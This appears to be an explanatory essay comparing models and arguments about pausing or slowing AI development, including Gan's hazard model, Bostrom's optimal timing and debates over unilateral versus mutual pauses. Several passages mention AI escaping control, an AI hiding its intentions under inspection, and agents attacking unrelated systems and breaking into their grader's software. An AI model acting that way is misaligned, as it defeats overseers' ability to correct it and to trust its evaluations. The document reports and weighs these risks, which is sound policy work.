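S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the main scenario, σ is the amount that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5% of compute, and y(s) adjusts this for other shares. Returns diminish steeply, so giving safety research all the compute, 20 times its usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

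λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The hazard rate, λ, is the state hazard, h, plus the product of the step hazard, k, and the speed of progress. Safety knowledge, S, scales both terms down, and adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate. What researchers learn about safety from an early model also lowers the hazard from every later one.

Five of the scenario's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The project assumes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as losing control of AI, and that enforced risk limits would lower that chance to about 40%. It also assumes that America's lead allows a year of delay and that there are three frontier companies.

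Gan chose most of the other inputs for illustration. Compute doubles every six months, and a company at full speed uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers. State and step hazards are equally large at full speed. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range, which the company crosses in the last three months.

Nobody has measured the safety productivity, σ. Gan estimates it by assuming that the whole fall from 75% to 40% comes from a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with compute frozen. Each month of ordinary safety research would then have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. This estimate is probably too high, because extra time would account for only part of that fall. If the extra year accounted for half of the fall in cumulative hazard, safety research would be about 40% as productive as Gan assumes.

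### Can a government limit both the danger and the delay?

Gan imagines a government that promises to keep the hazard from ever exceeding 0.0492 a month, or roughly 1.6% for each of the three companies, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. Under these limits, takeoff can last up to 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times to meet the limit. If the company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available.

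If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises, because even 30 months spent entirely on safety research would be too little. The 40% figure above is well below that threshold.

The company also needs compute to advance capabilities. In Gan's solution, *learn, then replay*, the company stops capability research for the first year and puts all its compute into safety. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, this takes one eighth of its compute instead of one half. The table sets the full-speed company's initial compute at 100 units.

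| Months of development | Total compute, on time | Half for research | Total compute, a year late | One eighth for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 18 | 800 | 400 | 3,200 | 400 |

At every stage, the late company uses as much compute for capability research as the company that started on time, so it progresses at the same speed. It can use the other seven eighths of its compute for safety.

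This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the chance falls to 2%. These results depend on both the year of delay and a shift in compute, with the company putting at least 87.5% of its compute into safety for two and a half years, up from 5%.

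Customers get no AI services for those 30 months. They lose all the value of the services over two years but only 13% over five, because the company has far more compute by the time it serves them again. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a plan with smaller losses for customers would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then spend 21% of its compute on capability research, 40% on safety and 39% on customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

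Gan assumes that a company's compute keeps doubling every six months even during 30 months without revenue, though such a company would have trouble paying for it. The plan could still work if compute grew more slowly. If compute doubled every two years, the late company would need 35% of its compute to repeat the path, and by Gan's formula the minimum safety productivity would rise by about 7%.

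### What a year of delay buys under different rules

Gan also compares six rules. Five delay some level of capability by 12 months, and the sixth causes no delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 |
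| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Monthly limit on hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 |
| More compute for safety, taken from customers, with no delay | 29.1 | 7.4 |

A one-year delay is worth 7 to 59 points, depending on when it comes and what the company does with its compute. Three of the rules that cause a one-year delay achieve less than moving compute to safety with no delay.

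The monthly limit does poorly because a company can stay just below it for a long time. Thirty months at the limit would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The lag does poorly because it slows progress mainly near the end of takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous. Slowing late can help if safety research speeds up as compute grows. In the version of Gan's model that assumes this, the lag lowers the risk by 36 points.

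### When to pause during takeoff

For a pause after which the company repeats its old path, Gan derives a simple formula for the cumulative hazard that one more month removes:

m · A − B.

In this formula, m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes (strictly, a rate), A is the hazard still to come, and B is the hazard of keeping the current model in service for another month. At the start of takeoff, mA − B is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so a month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. This figure follows almost directly from the assumption that a year's pause lowers that chance by 35 points, so it is not independent evidence of how much a month's pause reduces the risk.

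The formula is more useful for comparing dates. As takeoff proceeds, B rises because the current model is more dangerous, and A falls because less danger lies ahead. With safety research at its usual 5% of compute, a month of delay stops helping after month 15.9.

Gan's model begins once AI has automated coding, which most people in 2023 would have called late. Its result is therefore compatible with the view that later months are worth more, though the two seem to conflict. The result supports pausing near the start of takeoff, but it does not show whether anyone should have paused years earlier.

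Stronger models could also make safety research more productive. Gan finds that even if this research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, pausing at the start is still best. The best time to pause moves to month 9.2 if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end. Waiting until then lowers the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

### How a pause that teaches nothing can lower risk

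In Gan's model, the faster progress that follows a pause can reduce the danger, even if safety research achieves nothing at all.

Suppose a company stops capability research for 12 months at the start of takeoff. Its compute quadruples, so it can resume at twice its original research speed. Let t₀ be the month in which it would have reached some level without the pause, and t₁ the month in which it does so with the pause. If the pause starts in month z and lasts d months, then

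e^(γt₁) = e^(γt₀) + C, where C = e^(γz) · (e^(γd) − 1).

Research capacity grows at rate γ, doubling every 12 months. C is the research the company missed during the pause and has to make up. For a 12-month pause at the start, C is 1. The pause moves the end of takeoff from month 18 to month 23.2, a delay of only 5.2 months, so the catch-up share is about 56%.

The company spends less time at every level above the one where it paused. It crosses the second half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9, and because most of the danger is there, this saves a lot of state hazard. The change in cumulative hazard has two parts:

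- 12 months of waiting with the initial model, which is not very dangerous, add 0.028;
- faster progress through the later levels removes 0.201.

Cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. Waiting adds more risk if the pause starts later, when a more dangerous model is in service. A pause that starts in month 12.8 leaves the total risk unchanged, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points. The result also depends on the last levels being much more dangerous than the first. If all levels carried the same state hazard, the pause would only add 5.2 months of it.

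So far, step hazard has depended only on how far capabilities advance. Suppose instead that the step hazard per month rises with speed to the power ζ. A company going twice as fast spends half as long on each gain in capability, so the step hazard of a given gain is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

Speed makes no difference if ζ is 1, but if ζ is above 1, going faster makes each gain more dangerous. For instance, evaluators who have to examine three new models at once might miss faults they would have caught if they were examining only one.

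Gan notes that this could reverse the result but gives no numbers, though they can be calculated from the scenario's equations. After the 12-month pause, the company crosses the later levels between 1.35 and 2 times as fast as before. The true value of ζ is unknown, but if it is 2, the extra speed adds about 0.29 of step hazard. This is more than the 0.173 that the pause otherwise removes, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 78%. The effects cancel when ζ is about 1.6, so the pause would still reduce risk if hazard rose only slightly faster than speed.

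If safety research works, fast catch-up has another drawback, because it leaves less time to learn. A 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if the company then returns to its original path. If the company instead resumes with its full share of research compute, the best such pause leaves a 20% chance.

Gan leaves out much that could change these results. The model includes rivals only as a fixed limit on delay, and it assumes that companies obey the rules and that outside assessors can measure the hazard. Compute grows at the same rate whether or not companies hold back, although investors might withdraw after a long pause. The model also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, but AI far beyond human ability might still escape control later. In the main scenario, safety research doesn't speed up as AIs get better at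 research.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner on speed and survival

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the same trade-off for technology as a whole, over the entire future. If each level of technology has its own state hazard, moving through a dangerous period twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard. Stopping there is the worst choice, because a hazard that never falls will eventually cause a catastrophe. Faster progress can therefore raise short-term risk while improving the chance of long-term survival.

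For hazard that comes from progress itself, their answer depends on ζ. Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. Gan uses this result. If progress were the only source of danger, a complete stop would be safest.

Society's response can change that threshold. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they are willing to give up more of it for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if governments balance the two well and have already begun to restrict dangerous technologies, a brief acceleration raises risk only if

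ζ > 1 + β/(γ − 1).

In this formula, β measures how strongly the hazard responds to restrictions, and γ, which must be above 1 here, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If both are 2, the threshold is 3. But this assumes that one safety measure can protect against many dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases would do this, but safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately would not.

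A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and could easily be high. Neither version estimates the risk from AI, and the 2024 version warns that its results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

The 2024 version also contains an example that favours delay. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the level of technology, but safety tools and policies scale it down in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is calendar time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard stays finite and civilization may survive. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. Many supporters of an AI pause similarly believe that safety needs calendar time, which faster progress doesn't provide.

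### Bostrom's best date for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if the goal is to give people alive today the longest and best lives. He calls this a *person-affecting* view, which ignores the interests of people who might be born later. He also sets aside less familiar considerations such as the moral status of digital minds.

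His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. He takes people's average remaining life to be 40 years. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, this would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance, x, that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, so a person who would refuse to bet their life for a small chance of a very long one could reject the conclusion.

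People can also wait for AI to get safer, but some will die in the meantime. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. With 40 years of life left on average, the yearly chance of dying is also about 2.5%, so waiting roughly breaks even.

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast, which makes a long wait unnecessary, nor very slow, which makes it pointless. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay. Giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor shortens it, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

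He then divides the wait into the years before AGI exists and a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress moderately in the first period. Once researchers have the actual system, he expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

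Gan's model usually puts the best pause at the start of takeoff, while Bostrom's favors a later one, mainly because Gan's treats holding the finished system as much more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a company that stopped at the end of the full-speed path would face a state hazard of 0.6 a month, which gives a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month. Bostrom includes a case in which the world becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, but there the yearly death rate only doubles to one in 20. That is about 0.004 a month, less than a hundredth of Gan's figure. Someone who thinks a company can safely contain AGI while studying it should therefore prefer Bostrom's late pause, while someone who expects it to escape has reason to stop earlier.

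In another version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it as they make it safer. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date. This works only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. Bostrom's tests also can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The answer also depends on whose lives count. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) considered humanity as a whole and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best, at least in theory, if they make the survival of future generations more likely.

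### Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom calculates the best date as if someone could choose it. Nobody controls when AI arrives, so he also lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

- **Timing and design:** A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Badly designed rules could create paperwork without reducing the danger.
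- **Work that continues elsewhere:** Development could move underground, to less careful companies or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move it to the military, with less oversight and more interest in destructive uses.
- **International conflict:** Calls for a pause may draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race. Countries that sign an agreement might cheat or accuse one another of cheating.
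- **Politics:** If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. The campaign could also polarize opinion, radicalize some supporters and unite AI companies against safety researchers.
- **Effects on society:** A pause could cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another. Enforcing it might require a system of control that makes governments more totalitarian.
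- **Dangers that remain:** People would live for longer with the risks of existing AI, and with other risks that better AI might have reduced.
- **What happens afterwards:** An overhang could cause explosive progress in a world unused to intermediate models. If the pause lasts until ordinary computers can run dangerous AI, nobody may be able to govern it. Or the pause may never end, and people would lose the benefits permanently.

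Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes and leaves most of them out of his calculations of the best date. Many involve a failed campaign or a pause that companies and governments evade, so they count against attempting a pause more than against a pause that works. He adds that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by attracting more money for safety research.

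## Why people disagree on whether delay lowers total risk

In Gan's and Bostrom's models, delay can lower or raise total risk depending on the assumptions used, and people who argue about delay make very different assumptions. Some think alignment researchers need another year or two, while others think they need decades. They also disagree about who would gain an advantage during the delay, whether a ban would ever end, and how much risk is worth accepting to have advanced AI sooner.

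### How much time is enough

Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Amodei doesn't say this outright, and his plan also includes coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

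The AI Futures Project expects that making AI safe will require many years of slowdown, so it wants an international deal. If talks failed and the Chinese government was determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing, while trying to slow China down.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a far longer stop. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. Soares has written that 25 years seems fast for making the conceptual progress he thinks alignment needs.

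The table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points of risk each year of delay would remove under each view. It assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe without delay. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk much higher, but using one figure makes it easier to compare how fast each side expects research to reduce it.

| Effect of research | Closest to the view of | 1st year | 2nd year | 10th year | 20th year | Risk falls below 1% after |
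|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk every six months | Amodei | 30 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 years |
| Halves the risk every three years | AI Futures Project | 8.3 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 16 years |
| Achieves nothing for ten years, then removes one point a year | Yudkowsky and Soares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 49 years |

Under the first assumption, a year of delay lowers the risk a great deal, and a decade lowers it hardly more than three years would. Under the second, a year still helps but leaves the risk at about 32%. Domestic rules can add at most about a year before China catches up, so under this assumption, getting the risk much lower requires China's agreement.

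On the third assumption, a one-year pause would not lower the risk by itself, but it could do so by making a longer stop more likely. If it raised the chance of a 50-year agreement by five percentage points, it would lower the risk by two points (5% of 40). Lifland gives a similar reason for pausing soon, that it would show China the United States is serious.

Some people would say that a year of delay now would not help or would do harm. Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, expects researchers to learn little without newer models to study. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, a pause today would use up time and goodwill before the danger arrives.

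### Less careful developers

Decker also argues that safety depends on leading companies having a lead. They can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring, or by waiting whenever something looks risky, but only if they can afford to. If they paused now, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

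The researcher Carl Shulman likewise thought companies should save any voluntary pause for later, when it would achieve more. But he said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

Whether delay lowers total risk depends partly on how much ground careful developers lose to careless ones. Suppose a careful developer would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built advanced AI first, a careless one would have a 50% chance, and the careless one has a 10% chance of being first. The total risk is then 32%. If a year of delay lowers the careful developer's risk to 25% but lets the careless one gain ground, the total risk still falls as long as the careless developer's chance of being first stays below 28%.

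If the careful developer publishes what it learns and this lowers the careless developer's risk to 45%, the limit rises to 35%. Amodei relies on a similar effect when he says other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. So the argument about lost ground is strongest when developers differ greatly in how careful they are and when safety research helps only the company that does it.

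### The power needed to enforce a delay

A long international delay needs somebody to enforce it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) worries most that international restraint would tend to concentrate power and that democracies might unwisely cede ground to authoritarian governments. No existing body can enforce restraint on the whole world as a national government can on its own companies, and he isn't sure creating one would be desirable even if it made AI much safer. A single company that slows down on its own raises this problem far less.

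Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who estimated the compute used in algorithmic research) argued in 2023 that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens even though they agree that they want to, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. The price of computing has also halved every two to three years since 1945, so governments would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a computer. Even if a worldwide ban on chipmaking made hardware eleven times as expensive, the price would be back where it started in about a decade.

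Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. But he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too abstract to justify a police state, and pointed out that GPT-4 already seemed to understand ordinary human morality. Agents that attack unrelated computer systems and try to break into their grader's software are less abstract evidence, though people can still disagree about how much can be inferred from them about superintelligence.

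### Dangers that safe AI might have reduced

Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to threats that a safe superintelligence could protect them from, such as engineered pandemics. In 2022, Stephen McAleese weighed this against the reduction in AI risk that comes from more time for alignment research. He concluded that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

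The size of the AI risk matters less for one more year than how quickly that risk is falling. Let R be the risk from AI now, R′ the risk after a year's wait, and b the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented. Waiting a year lowers the total risk if

(1 − R′) · (1 − b) > 1 − R.

This illustration again uses invented rates and starts from an AI risk of 20%. Each entry shows how many percentage points a one-year delay takes off the total risk.

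| AI risk after a year's wait | Other risks 0.1% a year | Other risks 0.5% a year | Other risks 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 19.9% | 0.02 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

If research removes a full percentage point of AI risk, delay lowers total risk unless other dangers exceed about 1.2% a year. If it removes only a tenth of a point, other dangers of a little over 0.1% a year cancel the benefit.

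The calculation makes two doubtful assumptions: that superintelligence would end the other dangers immediately, and that delay leaves their yearly rate unchanged. AI may be making some of those dangers worse, for instance by helping people design biological weapons. If so, a pause that stops models from improving could keep that rate from rising. But a pause could also prolong a dangerous period if existing models stay in use and defences don't improve. Carlsmith guesses that counting other risks from AI strengthens the case for restraint overall, but says the effect depends on the risk and the form of restraint.

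### Alexander's argument against stopping alone

Much of the disagreement is about whether one developer should slow down if the others won't. In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that America and China both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter is willing to discuss whether China would agree or cheat, but can't get the opponent to discuss a mutual pause.

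Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, supports a mutual pause. His *Against SURA*, published in autumn 2026, argues against the idea that people should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines SURA's supporters as people who believe that a company worried about alignment must stop even if its rivals continue, that worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI on its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

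According to Mowshowitz, Alexander divides the possible strategies into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else, including a race in which the companies that take alignment most seriously try to stay ahead. Alexander thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so a large share of the possible good outcomes depends on Plan C. Careful companies and their alignment staff are essential to Plan C, and SURA would remove them from the race.

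Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies would widen their lead, then agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes critically dangerous. They would then work only on safety and release their AI at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin objects that this is effectively the same as an openly nationalist plan to race ahead of rivals. He argues that any group that believes it is the good one can follow the plan, whether or not that belief is right.

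Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a large share of good outcomes come from Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects moderate forms of SURA to help Plan C too, though he isn't sure. He also thinks people who quit while raising the alarm clearly have an effect.

### Irving's conditional pause

Irving replies that Alexander chose a weak version of one company stopping alone, and that Alexander admits this deep into his essay. In Irving's conditional pause, the company moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. It may also halt small-scale capability research. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else.

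A made-up example shows why the option to resume matters. Suppose three equally advanced companies are racing. The chance of catastrophe is 40% if the careful one wins and 50% if either of the others does. There is also a 10% chance of a general pause, which would lower the risk to 10%. The total risk is about 43%.

| What the careful company does | Its chance of winning if the race continues | Chance of a general pause needed to break even |
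|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 33% | (10% to begin with) |
| Stops for good | 0% | 17.5% |
| Pauses, then resumes if nobody follows | 30% | 10.8% |

If the company stops for good, its example has to raise the chance of a general pause by 7.5 percentage points to make up for leaving the race to its rivals. If it can resume and has lost only a little ground, an increase of less than one percentage point is enough. These figures exclude any benefit from moving its staff to alignment research, which would strengthen the case for the conditional pause.

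The comparison assumes that the company would resume, and at the right time. Irving doubts that companies would be more willing to promise to pause if others do than to pause unilaterally, because keeping that promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which companies rarely do. His own plan has a milder form of the same problem, since the company has to decide whether it counts if a rival announces a partial pause of its own.

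Alexander has since defended himself with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want any of them to do so while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace answers with the example of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest its members too. He also imagines a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a rival's.

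The two sets of analogies differ in what happens when the better side wins. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, but a company that wins the race to superintelligence has already built the dangerous system. The effect of the careful company leaving the race depends on how much safer it is than its rivals. In the example, its leaving adds more than three percentage points to the total risk if its own risk is 40%, but only about a third of a point if its own risk is 49%.

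### Carlsmith's slow-or-rush game

Governments face a similar choice. People often describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues that this description may be too pessimistic.

In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival rushes, your country has good reason to rush too. But if neither rushes, the chance of extinction might be only 10%. Rushing alone would then add 40 percentage points of extinction risk in return for a better position if everyone survived.

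To see when holding back is the better choice, suppose you value extinction at 0, a world led by the rival at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and a world led by your own country at 1. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. Your expected results are then as follows.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

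The best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If the rival sees things the same way, both going slowly and both rushing are stable outcomes, and each side stays slow if it trusts the other to. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. If a government always values a shared world halfway between a world it leads and one its rival leads, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma for it only when it values the rival-led world at less than about a ninth of the world it leads.

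Carlsmith notes that if two countries rush, one country's alignment work might fail where the other's would not, so the danger could be greater than if only one rushed. With the values above, if two-sided racing raised the chance of extinction above about 73%, going slowly would be best even against a rival who rushed.

Real governments may not reason this way. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush regardless and wouldn't want a mutual slowdown. Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If American officials treat Chinese racing as certain, they will race, and Chinese officials will then have good reason to do the same.

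### A ban with no end date

Matthew Barnett feared in 2023 that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that laws with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Authorities lifted some earlier moratoriums, such as those on recombinant DNA and on research that makes viruses more dangerous, but others became lasting bans, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning. In 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for a planned three months, but the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out.

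He thought an AI pause would tend to go the same way, because regulators would ask for proof that a new system was safe. He doubted anyone could supply this proof within decades, since an AI might hide its intentions even under close inspection. The overhang would also grow as the pause went on, making governments more reluctant to lift it.

Bostrom has voiced a milder form of the same worry. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he thinks people could become so concerned about AI that they never build it, though he considers this unlikely.

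Katja Grace is puzzled by the fear that AI development, once stopped, would never restart. She compares it to someone on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She suggests that people with this fear trust the present generation to make the decision far more than they trust later ones. She also thinks that regulating AI too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down.

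Barnett and Grace may disagree less about the facts than they seem to. A ban that ended after 30 years would confirm Barnett's forecast, because he meant a ban of more than ten years with no set end date, not necessarily a permanent one. It would also be consistent with Grace's view that an extremely long stop is unlikely. They disagree more about whether those 30 years would be a loss. If alignment takes as long as the AI Futures Project expects, safety requires a delay of more than ten years.

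Even a small chance of a permanent ban matters a lot to people like wolajacy, who thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If a permanent ban were as bad as extinction, a pause that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of never restarting by less than ten points. Barnett's 10 to 50% figure doesn't belong in that comparison because most of the bans it covers would eventually end.

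### How much risk justifies a year's wait

People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how much a year of delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. In a 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong, one commenter described people who would slow AI down only if each year of delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1%. This makes some sense for those who care only about people alive today, since nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year and advanced AI might cure ageing. But the commenter objected that a society that consistently followed this rule would more likely than not be extinct within a century. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of extinction over 100 years is 63%. At 0.1% a year it is about 10%, and at 0.01% about 1%.

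Another participant replied that the threshold doesn't decide most current arguments. The participant thought there was only about a 7% chance that the world would do as much to reduce the risk as even the 1% rule would justify. They also thought it would probably be sensible to wait about ten years before anyone builds vastly superhuman AI, and to rely in the meantime on closely controlled AIs no more capable than the best human experts.

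The earlier example, which started from a 40% risk, supports this reply. Suppose governments keep waiting as long as another year of delay would remove at least the required amount of risk.

| Least reduction that justifies a year | Wait if research halves the risk every six months | Wait if it halves the risk every three years | Risk left in the slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3 years | 10 years | 4% |
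| 0.1 points | 5 years | 20 years | 0.4% |
| 0.01 points | 6 years | 30 years | 0.04% |

Even the strictest of these requirements justifies a longer wait than the year or two Amodei hopes for. So people with very different thresholds could support the same policy for the next few years, and their disagreement would matter only if a long delay became possible.

If research achieves nothing for a decade, the thresholds matter from the start, because no year in that decade meets any of them. A 50-year stop would still remove all 40 points, or 0.8 points a year on average. Someone who judges the stop as a whole should reject it if they require a full point a year and accept it if they require a tenth of a point.

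### What would change Carlsmith's mind

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint with conditions. He thinks people who admit that survival might require slowing down, but oppose it in every case, are in effect planning to die if slowing down proves necessary. He wants governments and companies to build the means to slow AI down before they need them, and thinks even limited or temporary restraint could help a lot. He is relatively optimistic about domestic regulation, and thinks a company whose mistakes could kill everyone should have to make at least as detailed a safety case as a nuclear power plant operator.

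His support depends on what forms of restraint are available. He thinks that as people learn more about alignment and the political situation, they could find that every realistic option does more harm than good, even while a significant risk of losing control of AI remains. That could happen if the only enforceable agreement gave a few people too much power, or if slowing down let an authoritarian government take the lead. A failed attempt at restraint could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

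He argues that even people who expect alignment to be difficult should keep trying to learn how to make AI safe, starting with the AI systems that do alignment research. He rejects the idea that the AI safety community should give up on technical research and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.
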